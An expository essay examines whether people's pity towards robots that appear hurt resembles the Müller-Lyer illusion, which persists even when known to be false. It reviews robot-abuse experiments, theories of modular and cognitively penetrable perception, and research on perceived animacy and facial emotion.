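# Simulated robot emotion compared with visual illusions that persist when known to be false

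## The comparison between a robot's feelings and the Müller-Lyer lines

Many people feel pity, affection or unease towards a robot that acts sad or hurt, even though they believe it feels nothing. Several philosophers and scientists compare this with a visual illusion, often the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. The comparison suggests that knowing a robot feels nothing may change a person's reaction to it as little as knowing the lines are equal changes how they look. Here, an *emotional display* means a robot's face, voice, movement or words that seem to express a feeling, whether or not the robot has one. An *emotional response* means what the person feels towards the robot.

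In one online experiment, a participant watched a video of a person breaking the legs of a six-legged, spider-like robot one by one. The participant wrote afterwards that the robot "is not real and has no feelings", and yet "it made me feel a bit sad for some reason". In this experiment, reported in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to one of three videos of robot abuse, each about 35 seconds long. One showed the spider, another showed people kicking and pushing over a two-legged robot, and the third showed people striking, shoving and taunting a robot made by Unitree, which the paper describes as humanoid in one place and four-legged in another. Software coded the viewers' facial expressions through their webcams, and the viewers then rated the robot's eeriness and their own emotions and answered open questions in writing.

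The spider was the least likely of the three robots to arouse pity. Viewers rated it the least human, and they reported less anger after its video (a mean of 3.04 on the study's scale) than after the videos of the two-legged robot (4.19) and the Unitree robot (4.12). Many discussed the damage in engineering terms, and one concluded that the robot "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Others felt sorry for the spider but found their reaction odd. One wrote, "I did irrationally feel bad for it". Viewers with the same belief about the same machine therefore differed in whether they felt sad or indifferent. Yang and colleagues quote such remarks without counting them, and the ratings of anger and guilt cannot show how common each reaction was, because those emotions may be about the attacker. One person who saw the two-legged robot, for example, reported "Anger at the way people react to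 things that cannot fight back".

How people treat robots they can handle supports the same conclusion. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* describes a workshop in which Kate Darling and Hannes Gassert gave groups of people a Pleo, a toy dinosaur that cries and struggles when held upside down. After an hour of play, they asked the groups to attack the toys with an axe, and everyone refused. Everyone refused again when Darling offered to spare a group's own Pleo if the group destroyed another's. After a threat to smash all the dinosaurs, one person hesitated for a long time and then struck one. Reluctance to waste an expensive toy, or embarrassment at smashing it in front of others, could explain part of this. But *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of a robot's shutdown, summarises a 2023 experiment in which participants felt guiltier after destroying a robot than after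 destroying an object that did not respond to them. Waste alone would not obviously explain that difference.

### The four parts of the comparison

The Müller-Lyer figure has two horizontal lines of the same length, one above the other. Two short strokes at each end of the upper line slant outwards, like the feathers of an arrow, while those on the lower line slant back over it, like an arrowhead. The upper line looks longer. Franz Carl Müller-Lyer, a German psychiatrist and sociologist, published the figure in 1889. As the Illusions Index's *Müller-Lyer* notes, the upper line still looks longer to a viewer who knows that the lines are equal, a fact that the philosopher Jerry Fodor used to argue that vision depends on partly self-contained mental systems, or modules.

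In its careful form, the comparison between the lines and the robot has four parts.

| Part | The lines | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | Short strokes at the ends of two equal lines | An emotional display, such as a cry or a struggle to stand up |
| Experience | One line looks longer | The robot looks hurt |
| Contrary belief | The viewer believes that the lines are equal | The viewer believes that the robot feels nothing |
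| Persistence | One line still looks longer | The robot still looks hurt |

These four parts describe a pattern without explaining its cause. To say that the robot's display and the drawn lines produce the pattern through the same kind of mental mechanism is a further and much stronger claim.

A viewer who sees a robot as hurt without believing that it has no feelings is making an ordinary mistake. *A comparison of naturalist and antinaturalist explanations* describes work in which Sherry Turkle and colleagues showed children how the humanoid robot Cog worked and let them control its movements. Children who already thought Cog was alive continued to think so, and explained its failures to move by saying, for example, that it was tired. They had a stubborn belief rather than a *seen-through illusion*, which a person recognizes as an illusion and does not believe. The comparison with the Müller-Lyer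 lines also requires the appearance to persist, because many perceptual errors disappear once people know the truth. A coat on a door can look like a person in the dark, but for most people it stops doing so once they remember the coat. If the robot stopped looking hurt as soon as the viewer remembered the motors, it would resemble the coat more than the lines.

The table leaves out who has the illusion. Simmons (2026), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, includes this by treating an illusion as a tendency of a certain class of observers to misperceive a certain kind of thing in a certain way. The Müller-Lyer error comes with having a human visual system, which is why nobody blames a person for seeing the lines as unequal. The people who watched the spider robot fit this definition less well, since some felt sad and others were unmoved. They would fit it if the unmoved viewers also saw the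 robot as hurt and did not mind, but nobody asked whether they saw it that way.

### Seth's version

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, applies the comparison to artificial intelligence that seems conscious. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), Seth observes that people who believe an AI system is not conscious may still be unable to resist feeling that it is. Such illusions, Seth writes, "might be as impenetrable to our minds as some visual illusions". Seth states as fact that the Müller-Lyer lines will always look different, however often one sees them, and that "you cannot think your way out of it". Seth is more tentative about AI, writing again that the way people feel about it being conscious "might be similarly impervious" to what they think.

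In an earlier and more technical paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) writes that sufficiently advanced systems "may" produce illusions of consciousness that are *cognitively impenetrable*, meaning that their content does not change when the relevant beliefs change. A few lines later Seth makes a stronger claim, calling conscious-seeming AI "likely inevitable, for all of us", experts included. Seth presses this point because people might otherwise assume that expert knowledge or a firm opinion will protect them from feeling that a machine is conscious, or from the consequences of feeling so. Seth allows in a footnote that people might escape the illusion if a system becomes so good that it no longer seems humanlike at all, and reports an experience of this kind with the language model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025.

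Seth's subject, consciousness, is also wider than robot emotion. It means having any experience at all, including one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) gives the example of looking at a white wall. A chatbot could seem conscious in this sense without seeming to suffer. A robot that whimpers seems both conscious and suffering, so the comparison has to cover apparent suffering as well as the apparent consciousness in Seth's general version.

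### Looking hurt, feeling pity and being inclined to believe

Seth's verb "feel" can stand for several things, and much of the writing about robots shares the ambiguity. At least three claims tend to run together:

- The robot looks as if it feels.
- The person feels something for the robot.
- The person is inclined to believe that the robot feels.

A perceptual experience is a conscious state, such as seeing a yellow lemon on a shelf. The experience usually makes it reasonable to believe that a lemon is there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) explains, but it is distinct from the belief. On one influential view, which the encyclopedia's *The Contents of Perception* sets out, an experience conveys that certain conditions hold, and it is accurate if they do. Beliefs are accurate or inaccurate in a similar way. Someone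 who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines still has an experience that is accurate only if one line is longer, but believes that the lines are equal. The experience conflicts with the belief, yet the person does not hold contradictory beliefs.

It is less clear that "hurt" can be part of what a person sees. Philosophers disagree about whether visual experience includes only colours, shapes and locations, or also richer properties, such as being glad to see someone. If the first view is right, the viewer of the spider video saw jointed legs snapping and a body lurching, and any impression of pain came from some other part of the mind. The robot would then look hurt only in a loose sense, and "experience" in the table above would mean different things for the lines and the robot.

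An emotion, unlike a visual experience, has a *valence*. Seth says that emotions and moods present things as going well or badly. Pity is unpleasant and is about somebody's misfortune. Researchers often call the response to robots "empathy", but that word is too ambiguous to help much here. It can mean sharing what another feels, caring about another, imagining oneself in another's place, or working out what another thinks. If a robot has no feelings, nobody can share them, although a person can still care about the robot or imagine being in its place.

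Peters describes belief as a fairly stable disposition to take something as true across different situations. It normally responds to evidence, and nobody can adopt it at will. Peters lists ten attitudes that might lie behind the sentence "this chatbot is conscious", and several of them fall short of belief. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected. A companion chatbot's user may play along, as one does with a cartoon character. A cautious person may decide to treat the system as conscious in case it is, without judging that it is. An inclination to believe is also weaker than belief, since it is a pull towards a conclusion that the person may resist.

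All three claims appear in what viewers of the two-legged robot told Yang and colleagues. One said that the robot "seems so life-like", which concerns its look. Another found the video "painful to watch", which is an emotional response. A third found it hard "not to think of the robot as a living creature", which sounds like a pull towards belief. The appearance, the emotion and the pull towards belief need not occur together. Soldiers who work with the PackBot, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, have insisted on having a broken one repaired rather than replaced, and have held funerals with gun salutes for the ones they lost. Shared danger could explain that attachment whether or not the machine looked as if it felt anything. A bored viewer may see a robot's struggle as distress and feel nothing about it. Someone who has just measured the Müller-Lyer lines still sees a difference but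 would readily bet that they are equal, so an appearance can persist when the temptation to believe it has almost gone.

The robot looks hurt much as the lines look unequal, but nothing in the Müller-Lyer illusion corresponds to pity, so the comparison needs a further step to explain it. Pity may depend on the robot's looking hurt and last as long as the robot looks that way. Alternatively, pity may itself resist belief, regardless of how the robot looks. Some philosophers attribute empathy with robots to a perceptual illusion, which amounts to the first explanation. The remark about the spider robot supports neither explanation, because the participant reported feeling sad but did not say that the robot looked hurt.

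In an older statement of the idea, *It's Westworld. What's Wrong With Cruelty to Robots?*, Bloom and Harris (2018) shift from a claim about how a robot would appear to a claim about what people would believe, without marking the change. They first imagine a robot that looks like a beautiful stranger and holds an intelligent conversation, and predict that it would be "irresistible to see this creature as a person", whatever one's philosophical views. They then discuss the television series *Westworld*, in which human actors play tormented robots, and say that a viewer may still raise the question of robot consciousness intellectually but that in the gut "you already know the answer". A viewer who knows in the gut that the robot suffers believes that it does, whereas someone looking at the Müller-Lyer lines can see them as unequal while knowing that they are equal.

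A person's belief that a robot feels nothing may also be less firm than it sounds. Peters points out that a person can sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious and still feel guilty after insulting one, and suggests that the guilt may reveal an opposing attitude that the person is largely unaware of. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, similarly distinguishes users who explicitly believe that a chatbot is conscious from users with only "a vague feeling that there is a mind behind the scenes". If the viewer who felt "a bit sad" half believed that the spider robot could suffer, the comparison with the Müller-Lyer lines fails, because a person who knows that illusion fully believes the lines are equal. If the viewer fully disbelieved that the robot could suffer, the sadness could be a seen-through illusion. The viewer's written comment is consistent with either reading. Peters notes that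 studies of how people attribute consciousness to AI have so far relied on self-report alone, which would miss attitudes that people cannot report.

Calling any of this an illusion assumes that the robot does not feel. Most of the literature assumes this about present machines, and according to Comșa, most experts lean against the view that current AI is conscious, whichever theory they favour. The public is more divided. In one representative survey, about 20 per cent of American adults judged that sentient AI already exists. Experts are much less sure about later systems. Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers in which 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. Simmons argues that nobody can sort the illusory attributions from the correct ones without a theory of machine consciousness, and there is no agreed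 test to use instead. The following sections nonetheless assume at first that present robots feel nothing, and examine that assumption under "What the error is, and how anyone would know".

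## Why the lines go on looking unequal

Psychologists have run thousands of experiments on the Müller-Lyer illusion and still disagree about what causes it, but they disagree much less about whether it persists when viewers know the lines are equal. An explanation of why one line looks longer may not explain why it still looks longer after the viewer has measured both.

### Measuring the illusion

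Researchers can measure the illusion by asking a viewer to adjust one of the two long lines, or shafts, until it looks equal to the other. Someone who saw the lengths accurately would make the shafts equal, so the mismatch is the size of the illusion. Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, used this method with 30 volunteers. Each sat 76 cm from a screen and adjusted a shaft with a mouse, with no time limit or feedback. The fixed shaft was about 106 mm long, and the adjustable one started at a random length. In some trials the volunteers adjusted the shaft with arrowheads, and in others they adjusted the shaft whose short strokes, or fins, slant outwards like feathers. Testing both helps to separate the illusion from a habit of making any adjustable line too long or too short.

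In 1992 Suzuki and Arashida found that the two shafts looked equal when the arrowhead shaft was 1.28 times as long as the feathered one, as Amir and Firestone (2025) report in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* At that ratio, a viewer adjusting the arrowhead shaft to match a feathered shaft of 100 mm would make it 128 mm long, so the illusion would measure 28 mm, or 28 per cent. A viewer adjusting the feathered shaft to match an arrowhead shaft of 100 mm would make it about 78 mm long. Other drawings give other values, since the illusion varies with the angle of the fins.

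A measurement like this can show whether knowledge weakens the illusion without removing it, which a viewer's remark that one line "still looks longer" cannot. It also lets researchers compare illusions. Jastrzębowska and colleagues tested 13 illusions and found no significant correlations between people's susceptibility to one and to another. People therefore do not seem to have a general susceptibility to illusions that would also predict how strongly they react to a robot.

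### Rival explanations of the illusion

The best-known explanation comes from the psychologist Richard Gregory, who proposed in 1963 that the fins act as cues to depth. The feathered shaft resembles the far corner of a room, where the edges of the floor and ceiling spread outwards from the vertical line between the walls. The shaft with arrowheads resembles the near corner of a building seen from outside, where the edges run back from the vertical line. Distant objects cast smaller images on the eye, but vision normally corrects for this, so a person walking away does not seem to shrink. If the visual system makes the same correction for a flat drawing, the shaft that resembles a far corner looks longer and the one that resembles a near corner looks shorter.

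Amir and Firestone collect several findings against this explanation. The illusion remains when semicircles replace the fins, and even when the figure is nine dots with no lines. It also occurs in touch. Suzuki and Arashida asked blindfolded people to trace raised versions of the figure with a finger, and obtained a ratio of 1.3, almost the same as for vision. A fingertip does not receive a flat image of a solid scene, so nothing in touch links fins to corners as perspective does in vision.

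Gregory had also relied on the case of a man who gained his sight after about fifty years of blindness and seemed largely unaffected by such illusions. In 2015, however, Gandhi and colleagues tested nine Indian children, aged 8 to 16, within hours of first seeing clearly after cataract surgery. All nine picked the expected line as longer in every version of the figure. The sample was small, and some of the children may previously have detected light, dark and nearby movement. But if the illusion required years of looking at corners, none should have shown it consistently.

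Another explanation shares Gregory's idea that the illusion reflects how images usually arise, but does not depend on corners. In 2005 Howe and Purves used a laser scanner to record the distance of every point in photographs of grass, trees and slopes. They then searched the photographs for patterns matching the Müller-Lyer figure. Patterns like the feathered shaft were more likely to come from physically longer things, and adding photographs of buildings made no difference. A visual system adapted to such scenes might therefore see the feathered shaft as longer. This does not explain why the illusion also occurs in touch, however, and Amir and Firestone suspect that the full explanation is broader.

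Müller-Lyer thought that people judge a line together with its surroundings. Ross Day later developed this into the theory that the visual system compromises between the length of the shaft and that of the whole figure, which is longer when the fins slant outwards. In *Testing day*, Mundy (2014) tested the theory on 306 people. Some spent five minutes reporting the overall shape of figures made up of smaller shapes, and others reported the smaller shapes. The first group then showed a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than a control group, and the second a weaker one. This fits Day's theory, but it also fits a rival theory that the fins make people misplace the ends of the shaft, because attention to the whole figure could strengthen that effect too.

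Other theories attribute the illusion to blurring of the visual image, or to eye movements that overshoot the ends of the shaft. Neither explains why people blind from birth feel the illusion when they trace the raised figure. The illusion in touch could have a separate cause, but that seems less likely because the illusion is about equally strong in both senses, and people more susceptible to one version are also more susceptible to the other.

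Many researchers now suspect that several mechanisms contribute. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, says that nobody has yet found a satisfactory explanation and questions whether the visual system follows anything like Gregory's rules for scaling size. None of the theories includes the viewer's beliefs among the causes of the illusion, but they do not explain why the illusion persists after the viewer learns that the lines are equal.

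### Fodor's modules

Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) offers an explanation of why the illusion persists. It lists nine features that modules, such as the visual system, tend to have. Only one of the nine would by itself make the illusion persist.

| Feature | What it means for the lines | Would it alone make the illusion persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system handles things like shapes and lengths, not prices or arguments | No. It could still use beliefs about length |
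| Mandatory operation | A viewer who looks at the lines cannot choose not to see their lengths | No. A process that nobody can stop could still use the measurement |
| Limited access | The viewer notices that one line looks longer, but not the steps that lead to this | No. The hidden steps could include the measurement |
| Speed | The difference appears almost at once | No. A fast process could give a new result after the measurement |
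| Informational encapsulation | The system cannot draw on the viewer's belief that the lines are equal | Yes, as long as the drawing stays the same |
| Shallow output | The system delivers simple properties, such as length, and not the verdict "trick drawing" | No. A belief could alter a simple property |
| Fixed neural architecture | Particular brain circuits do the work | No. Other circuits could pass the belief on to them |
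| Characteristic breakdown | Damage to those circuits impairs vision in recognisable ways | No. This concerns how the system fails |
| Characteristic development | The ability develops at a typical pace and in a typical order | No. This concerns how the system arises |

Measuring the lines gives the viewer a new belief but leaves the drawing and the light from it unchanged. If the visual system works only from that light, it produces the same result as before. Fodor called this restriction *informational encapsulation* and regarded it as the essence of a module.

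Encapsulation differs from speed. A viewer can stare at the lines for a minute and still see a difference in length. A skilled chess player may spot a threat instantly, but that judgment is not encapsulated, because telling the player that the game has different rules today changes what the player counts as a threat.

Automatic responses can also depend on what a person believes. Someone who hears a bang outside may automatically think of fireworks. If they have just learned that a neighbour is knocking down a wall, they may think of the wall instead, just as automatically. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used the Müller-Lyer lines to illustrate "System 1", his term for mental processes that are fast, automatic and effortless. The term covers responses to both the bang and the lines, so it does not specify whether a response resists belief. An instant, involuntary wince when a robot falls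 therefore does not show that the wince would persist if the person's beliefs changed.

Fodor's explanation also risks being circular. If the illusion's persistence were the only evidence that vision is encapsulated, then citing encapsulation to explain the persistence would add little. The explanation is informative only if beliefs generally do not affect vision, which has long been disputed.

### Pylyshyn's thesis

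In *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (1999), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended a limited version of the claim. He argued that beliefs, expectations and wishes cannot influence *early vision*, the part of the visual process that works out the shapes and surfaces of objects. They can influence what happens before it, when a person directs attention to a particular place, and what happens afterwards, when the person uses memory to identify the object and decides what to believe.

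Pylyshyn calls a system cognitively penetrable if beliefs and goals can alter its results in a way that is logically related to their content. Solving a crossword is penetrable because new information changes the answer in a way that follows from that information. Vision would be penetrable too if measuring the Müller-Lyer lines made them look equal. If worry about the measurement blurred the viewer's sight, that would not count as penetration, because the blur would have no logical relation to what the viewer believed.

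On this account, early vision can process images in sophisticated ways without drawing on the viewer's beliefs. Its built-in assumptions about light and geometry apply whether or not the viewer would agree with them. Gregory's depth correction, if it exists, could be one of these assumptions.

Early vision delivers the shape of a robot's bent leg, but recognising the robot as hurt seems to belong to the later stage, which memory and belief can influence. Pylyshyn's thesis therefore gives no reason to expect that a robot will go on looking hurt to someone who believes it feels nothing. *Cognitive impenetrability of early vision does not imply cognitive impenetrability of perception* (1999), a commentary published with Pylyshyn's paper, similarly argues that early vision is at best one component of perception, and not the one that most theories of knowledge-driven perception are about.

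### Studies in which belief seems to change sight

In *Cognition does not affect perception* (2016), Firestone and Scholl go further and challenge the idea that beliefs, wishes, emotions or similar states affect anything people see. They counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported such effects, and argued that none provides convincing evidence. They attributed the reports to six recurring errors.

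Researchers sometimes mistake a change in what people conclude for a change in how things look. In one study, people who had thrown a heavy ball at a target gave larger estimates of its distance than people who had thrown a light ball. Another team later asked one group how far away the target visually appeared, and asked another how far away they felt it was, taking non-visual factors into account. Only the second group showed the effect.

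Participants may also guess what the experimenter expects. People wearing a heavy backpack judged a hill to be steeper, but not when the experimenters told them the backpack held monitoring equipment.

Other researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts one, but never check that it disappears where the theory predicts none. In one experiment, people who had thought about an unethical act rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with grey patches instead of numbers. If guilt made everything look darker, the patches would look darker too, and the two changes would cancel out. The participants still chose darker patches, so guilt cannot have changed how the room looked.

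Features of the pictures themselves can cause an illusion. A Black face looks darker than a White face of the same average brightness, and researchers took this as evidence that racial categories affect what people see. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two faces until most viewers thought they belonged to people of the same race, and those viewers still judged the blurred Black face to be darker.

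Shifts of attention can produce similar mistakes. A Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to face first one way and then the other. It switches because the viewer attends to a different corner, though it appears to switch at will. Firestone and Scholl compare this to moving one's eyes, which changes the input to vision but not how vision processes it.

Memory explains the last group of errors. People identify briefly flashed words about morality more accurately than unrelated words, probably because related words bring one another to mind. The effect had seemed to show that moral concerns sharpen sight, but words about clothing produced the same advantage.

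These retests are persuasive about the effects they cover. Firestone and Scholl apply the same criticism to dozens of studies that nobody had retested, but for those they can show only that the evidence is inconclusive. They admit that they have fewer test cases for attention than for the other errors, and that race could still have contributed to how the original, unblurred faces looked.

Defenders of such effects can also question where Firestone and Scholl draw the boundary of perception. They acknowledge that attention sometimes does more than select a location, and may help determine which of several possible images a person sees. If a belief directs attention and attention determines what the person sees, it is reasonable to say that the belief has influenced perception. Firestone and Scholl would reply that attention has the same effect whatever the reason for it, so the content of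 the belief makes no difference to that effect.

The deeper disagreement is with *predictive processing*, a theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and revises the prediction when it is wrong. On this theory, what a person sees is the brain's best estimate, combining predictions with incoming signals and giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The philosopher Andy Clark, a leading advocate, concludes that there may be no "real distinction between perception and belief". Karl Friston, the neuroscientist whose work underlies much of the theory, co-wrote a reply to Firestone and Scholl, *Perception, As You Make It* (Vinson, Abney and colleagues, 2017).

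Predictive processing can accommodate the Müller-Lyer illusion without assuming that vision is encapsulated. On this view, a belief such as "these lines are equal" can in principle influence vision, but it is abstract and may carry very little weight against the detailed expectations that guide the perception of shapes. Fodor's challenge remains awkward, because someone who has just measured the lines could hardly be more certain that they are equal, and the theory has to explain why so firm a belief counts for so little. The illusion's persistence alone is not enough to tell whether vision cannot use the belief or other expectations always outweigh it. If a belief did change how the lines looked in dim light or fog, where the signals from the eyes are less reliable, that would favor predictive processing.

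### Practice and culture

Repeated practice can shrink the illusion, according to *Specificity of tilt illusion reduction through perceptual learning*, so Anil Seth's remark that the lines will always look different, however often one sees them, needs some qualification. Simply looking closely at an illusion can weaken it for a while, perhaps because the visual system adapts or attention shifts. Training can have longer effects. In *Improved fidelity of orientation perception*, training reduced the tilt illusion, in which surrounding stripes make other stripes seem to lean, and the reduction lasted more than four months.

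A person who reads that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal believes it at once, but the lines still look unequal. Practice, by contrast, exposes the visual system to many examples and may gradually change how it responds to them, whatever the person believes. Firestone and Scholl describe a similar case. In an ambiguous picture, viewers tend to see a familiar outline, such as a woman's profile, as the object rather than the background. This tendency vanishes when the picture is upside down, even if the viewers know what the outline shows, so it depends on past exposure to the upright shape and not on knowledge. Experiments on practice must still rule out the simpler possibility that trained viewers see the same difference as before and have learned to correct their answers for it.

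In the 1960s Marshall Segall and colleagues showed the Müller-Lyer figure to nearly 2,000 people in 16 groups around the world. The illusion was strongest among Americans and Europeans, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa and some other groups hardly experienced it. The researchers suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to see the lines as corners. McCauley and Henrich later used these results against Fodor, arguing that his favourite example of a fixed feature of vision depends on the surroundings people grow up in.

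Amir and Firestone argue that this is almost certainly false. Besides the newly sighted children and the touch version of the illusion, they point to guppies. Researchers raised these fish in a tank with gravel and plants and trained them to swim to the longer of two lines for food. When shown the Müller-Lyer figure, the guppies chose the line that looks longer to people.

The cross-cultural data are also weaker than their reputation. South African mine labourers, who worked among tunnels and rails, were among the groups least susceptible to the illusion, as were Bété farmers, who lived in rectangular houses. Segall's team excluded more than half the participants in some groups, and admitted that including everyone would have brought the results for the Zulu, most of whom lived in round huts, closer to those for the Western groups. Firestone defends the view that vision resists cognition,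 so he has a stake in the matter, but the findings on children and guppies are hard to explain if the illusion comes from exposure to carpentry. The wider dispute continues because comparisons of British and American city dwellers with rural Namibians have found differences in other visual effects.

Even if Segall had been right, Fodor's main argument would still hold. Growing up among corners might shape how a person's vision develops, but that would not mean the person could later change how the lines look by learning that they are equal. For the same reason, a response to robots could vary between cultures, or fade after months of living with one, and still persist despite what a person believes at the time.

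### What an impenetrable response would have to show

A response to a robot must meet a demanding standard to be comparable to the Müller-Lyer illusion. The person must really hold a contrary belief while responding, as someone who has measured the lines does, and that belief must bear on what the response presents. Learning that a robot has no feelings would test whether it still looks hurt, but learning that it is expensive would not.

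To be impenetrable, a response must stay the same when a person's belief changes, not merely persist. Suppose that uninformed viewers set the arrowhead shaft at 128 mm to match a 100 mm line, and informed viewers set it at 114 mm. The informed viewers would still see an illusion, but knowledge would have halved it. Likewise, if pity for a robot dropped by half when people learned that it felt nothing, the pity would have persisted without being impenetrable. An experimenter therefore has to compare how strongly people respond when they hold different beliefs about the same robot doing the same thing.

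Firestone and Scholl's criticisms also apply to such an experiment. People who know that a robot feels nothing may report less pity because they think pity would be foolish, or more because they think the experimenter hopes for it. They may also look away from the robot's face and miss the cues. If the pity declines, the experimenter has to show that the belief changed the response itself and not only the report or the direction of gaze. If it does not decline, the experimenter has to show that the experiment was sensitive enough to detect a change and that the participants believed what they were told.

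## How movement, face and voice come to look like feeling

People see feelings in things far simpler than a robot. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a short film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. They asked a first group of 34 students to write down what happened. One student used geometrical terms almost throughout, but even she called the large triangle "he" by the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. In a typical account, a man fights a rival over a girl, the couple escape him, and he becomes so "blinded by rage and frustration" that he cannot open his own door.

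Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 people to treat the shapes as people and gave them a list of questions. Thirty-five called the large triangle aggressive, mean or something similar, and 27 called the disc frightened, timid or dependent. Thirty-four said the large triangle broke the house because it was angry that the others had escaped. These answers are weaker evidence than the first group's, since questions such as "What kind of a person is the big triangle?" encouraged such descriptions.

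Some parts of the story depended on the movements much more directly than others. When the large triangle reached the small one, it stopped, and the small one immediately began to move in the same direction. Heider and Simmel call the impression of a blow "phenomenally compelling" and explain it by the timing and direction of the two movements. They showed a third group the film backwards, which swapped the order of the movements, and the small triangle then seemed to hit the large one.

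Viewers could see a blow in a fraction of a second of movement, but the motives and emotions they saw, such as joy and fear, depended on what they took the rest of the story to be. Most thought the disc went into the house to hide because a fight was going on outside, but the same move could have been a visit. When the two small shapes circled each other, eight of the second group said the shapes were happy, probably because the large triangle had just been locked in. When the film was played backwards, nearly all viewers still saw the shapes as people, but their stories varied widely. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner escaping execution, and in another it was a father quarrelling with his wife about their child.

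Some of the students were also plainly enjoying themselves. One wrote of "our hero and his sweet" and apologised for not having caught the exact conversation. That sounds more like a response to a puppet show than an illusion. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer interpret people's dealings with robots in the same way. According to *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, the 1944 paper has more than 3,000 citations, and many researchers still use the original film.

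### Seeing a chase without being asked about it

The philosopher Stephen Butterfill argues in *Perceiving Expressions of Emotion* (2015) that what people say about such films cannot show that they perceive mental states. People also say they can see that a vase is valuable or a chair is old, but few would conclude that price and age are part of visual experience in the way shape is. Verbal reports do not settle even simpler questions, such as whether people see the green that a leaf and an unripe tomato have in common as well as the particular shade of each. Butterfill points out that Heider and Simmel never claimed otherwise. In a footnote, they define "perception" as any cognitive response that follows stimulation of the senses, which would include a considered opinion.

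Gao, McCarthy and Scholl avoided this difficulty in 2010 by measuring how well people played a game. *The automaticity of perceiving animacy* (Van Buren, Uddenberg and Scholl, 2015) describes the earlier experiments and adds another. In the 2010 game, players steered a disc around a screen full of randomly drifting darts. In one condition, every dart kept pointing at the player's disc, and the darts seemed to hunt it like a pack of wolves. In another, every dart kept pointing 90 degrees away from the disc, and the same kind of drifting looked aimless. Players had to avoid touching the darts while escaping another disc that really was chasing them.

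Players' success at avoiding capture was up to 40 per cent lower when the darts pointed at them than when the darts pointed 90 degrees away. Performance did not suffer when the darts all pointed at some other disc. This control matters because darts all pointing at one spot might distract people or make the darts' positions harder to judge, whether or not anything looked alive. If that were the cause, performance should have suffered whichever disc the darts pointed at.

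The players in that game had to watch the darts, so they might have treated them as hunters to cope with the task. Van Buren and colleagues therefore made the darts irrelevant. They asked 40 people to collect ten small "food" dots, one after another, as fast as possible, while 13 darts and a circle moved in the background. They told everyone to ignore the background. Each round took about 14 seconds. Each person played eight rounds with the darts pointing at their disc, eight with the darts turned 90 degrees away, and eight with the darts pointing at the circle.

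People took longer to collect the food when the darts pointed at them than in either of the other conditions. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, or a few seconds at most over the whole experiment. The overall comparison of the three conditions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .064). Because the differences were so small and nobody had used the task before, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 new people. They found the same pattern, with a significant overall result and a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. What slowed people down is less clear. They did not take more roundabout routes. They moved more slowly in the first experiment, as if slightly frozen by a threat, but barely did so in the second.

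Butterfill's objection does not apply to either experiment, because nobody had to describe the darts. But neither experiment shows that the impression of a chase persists when people know it is false. Van Buren and colleagues told people to ignore the darts, which tests whether the effect persists when people try to ignore it. A player who believed the darts were hunters would have slowed down just as much as one who knew they were drifting at random. Van Buren and colleagues also say that perceived animacy, the impression that something is alive, persists despite knowledge, but they rely on a review of earlier work for this claim.

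The controls also leave a small gap. The darts pointed at the player's disc only in the wolfpack condition, so they might have drawn the player's attention back to it and away from the food without looking alive. The researchers call the way the effect arises "elusive". Still, perception of a chase is the most natural explanation for the two sets of results together. In *Perceiving Agency*, Westfall draws on animacy research to argue that people perceive agents and their behaviour, and do not just infer that they are there.

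However, an agent need not have feelings. A guided missile has none, but a person who sees it as chasing its target is seeing it correctly. The dart experiments make it plausible that a robot can look alive, or seem to be pursuing something, before the viewer has formed any opinion about it, but they give no evidence that it can look hurt in the same way.

### From an expression to an emotion

Emotions that show in a face are the best candidates for emotions that people perceive. Researchers can blend a photograph of one expression into a photograph of another in equal physical steps. Most neighbouring pairs in the series are hard to tell apart, but one pair is easier because its two faces fall on different sides of the boundary between, say, happiness and fear. Butterfill reviews evidence that people sort faces like this from about five months of age, that some of the sorting takes place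 within about 200 milliseconds, and that it depends little on what the person is trying to do. The objection to verbal reports does not apply to these experiments, since they measure how well people tell faces apart. Butterfill knew of direct evidence from both brain recordings and behaviour only for happy and fearful faces.

Classifying a face as smiling is not enough to perceive that the person is happy, because the same arrangement of facial muscles can express intense joy or intense anguish, depending on the body's posture. Butterfill offers what he calls a "wild conjecture" about why the visual system would classify such ambiguous faces. It may classify actions, such as smiling, by what they are directed at achieving, much as a listener hears the same sound as different consonants in different words. As Butterfill says, no direct evidence supports this, but it would fit the finding that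 context affects even rapid responses to faces.

Butterfill then describes a modest sense in which an emotion might enter into what a person sees. If a thumb covers part of a drawing, the viewer may have the impression of a complete triangle behind it. Moving the thumb away reveals that there is no complete triangle, yet the impression returns when the thumb goes back. The viewer's experience includes an expectation about the hidden part, which survives the knowledge that it is wrong. An emotion could work similarly, by shaping what the viewer expects a face or body to do next. Someone watching a robot cry out might then perceptually expect it to recoil, whatever they believe about its inner life.

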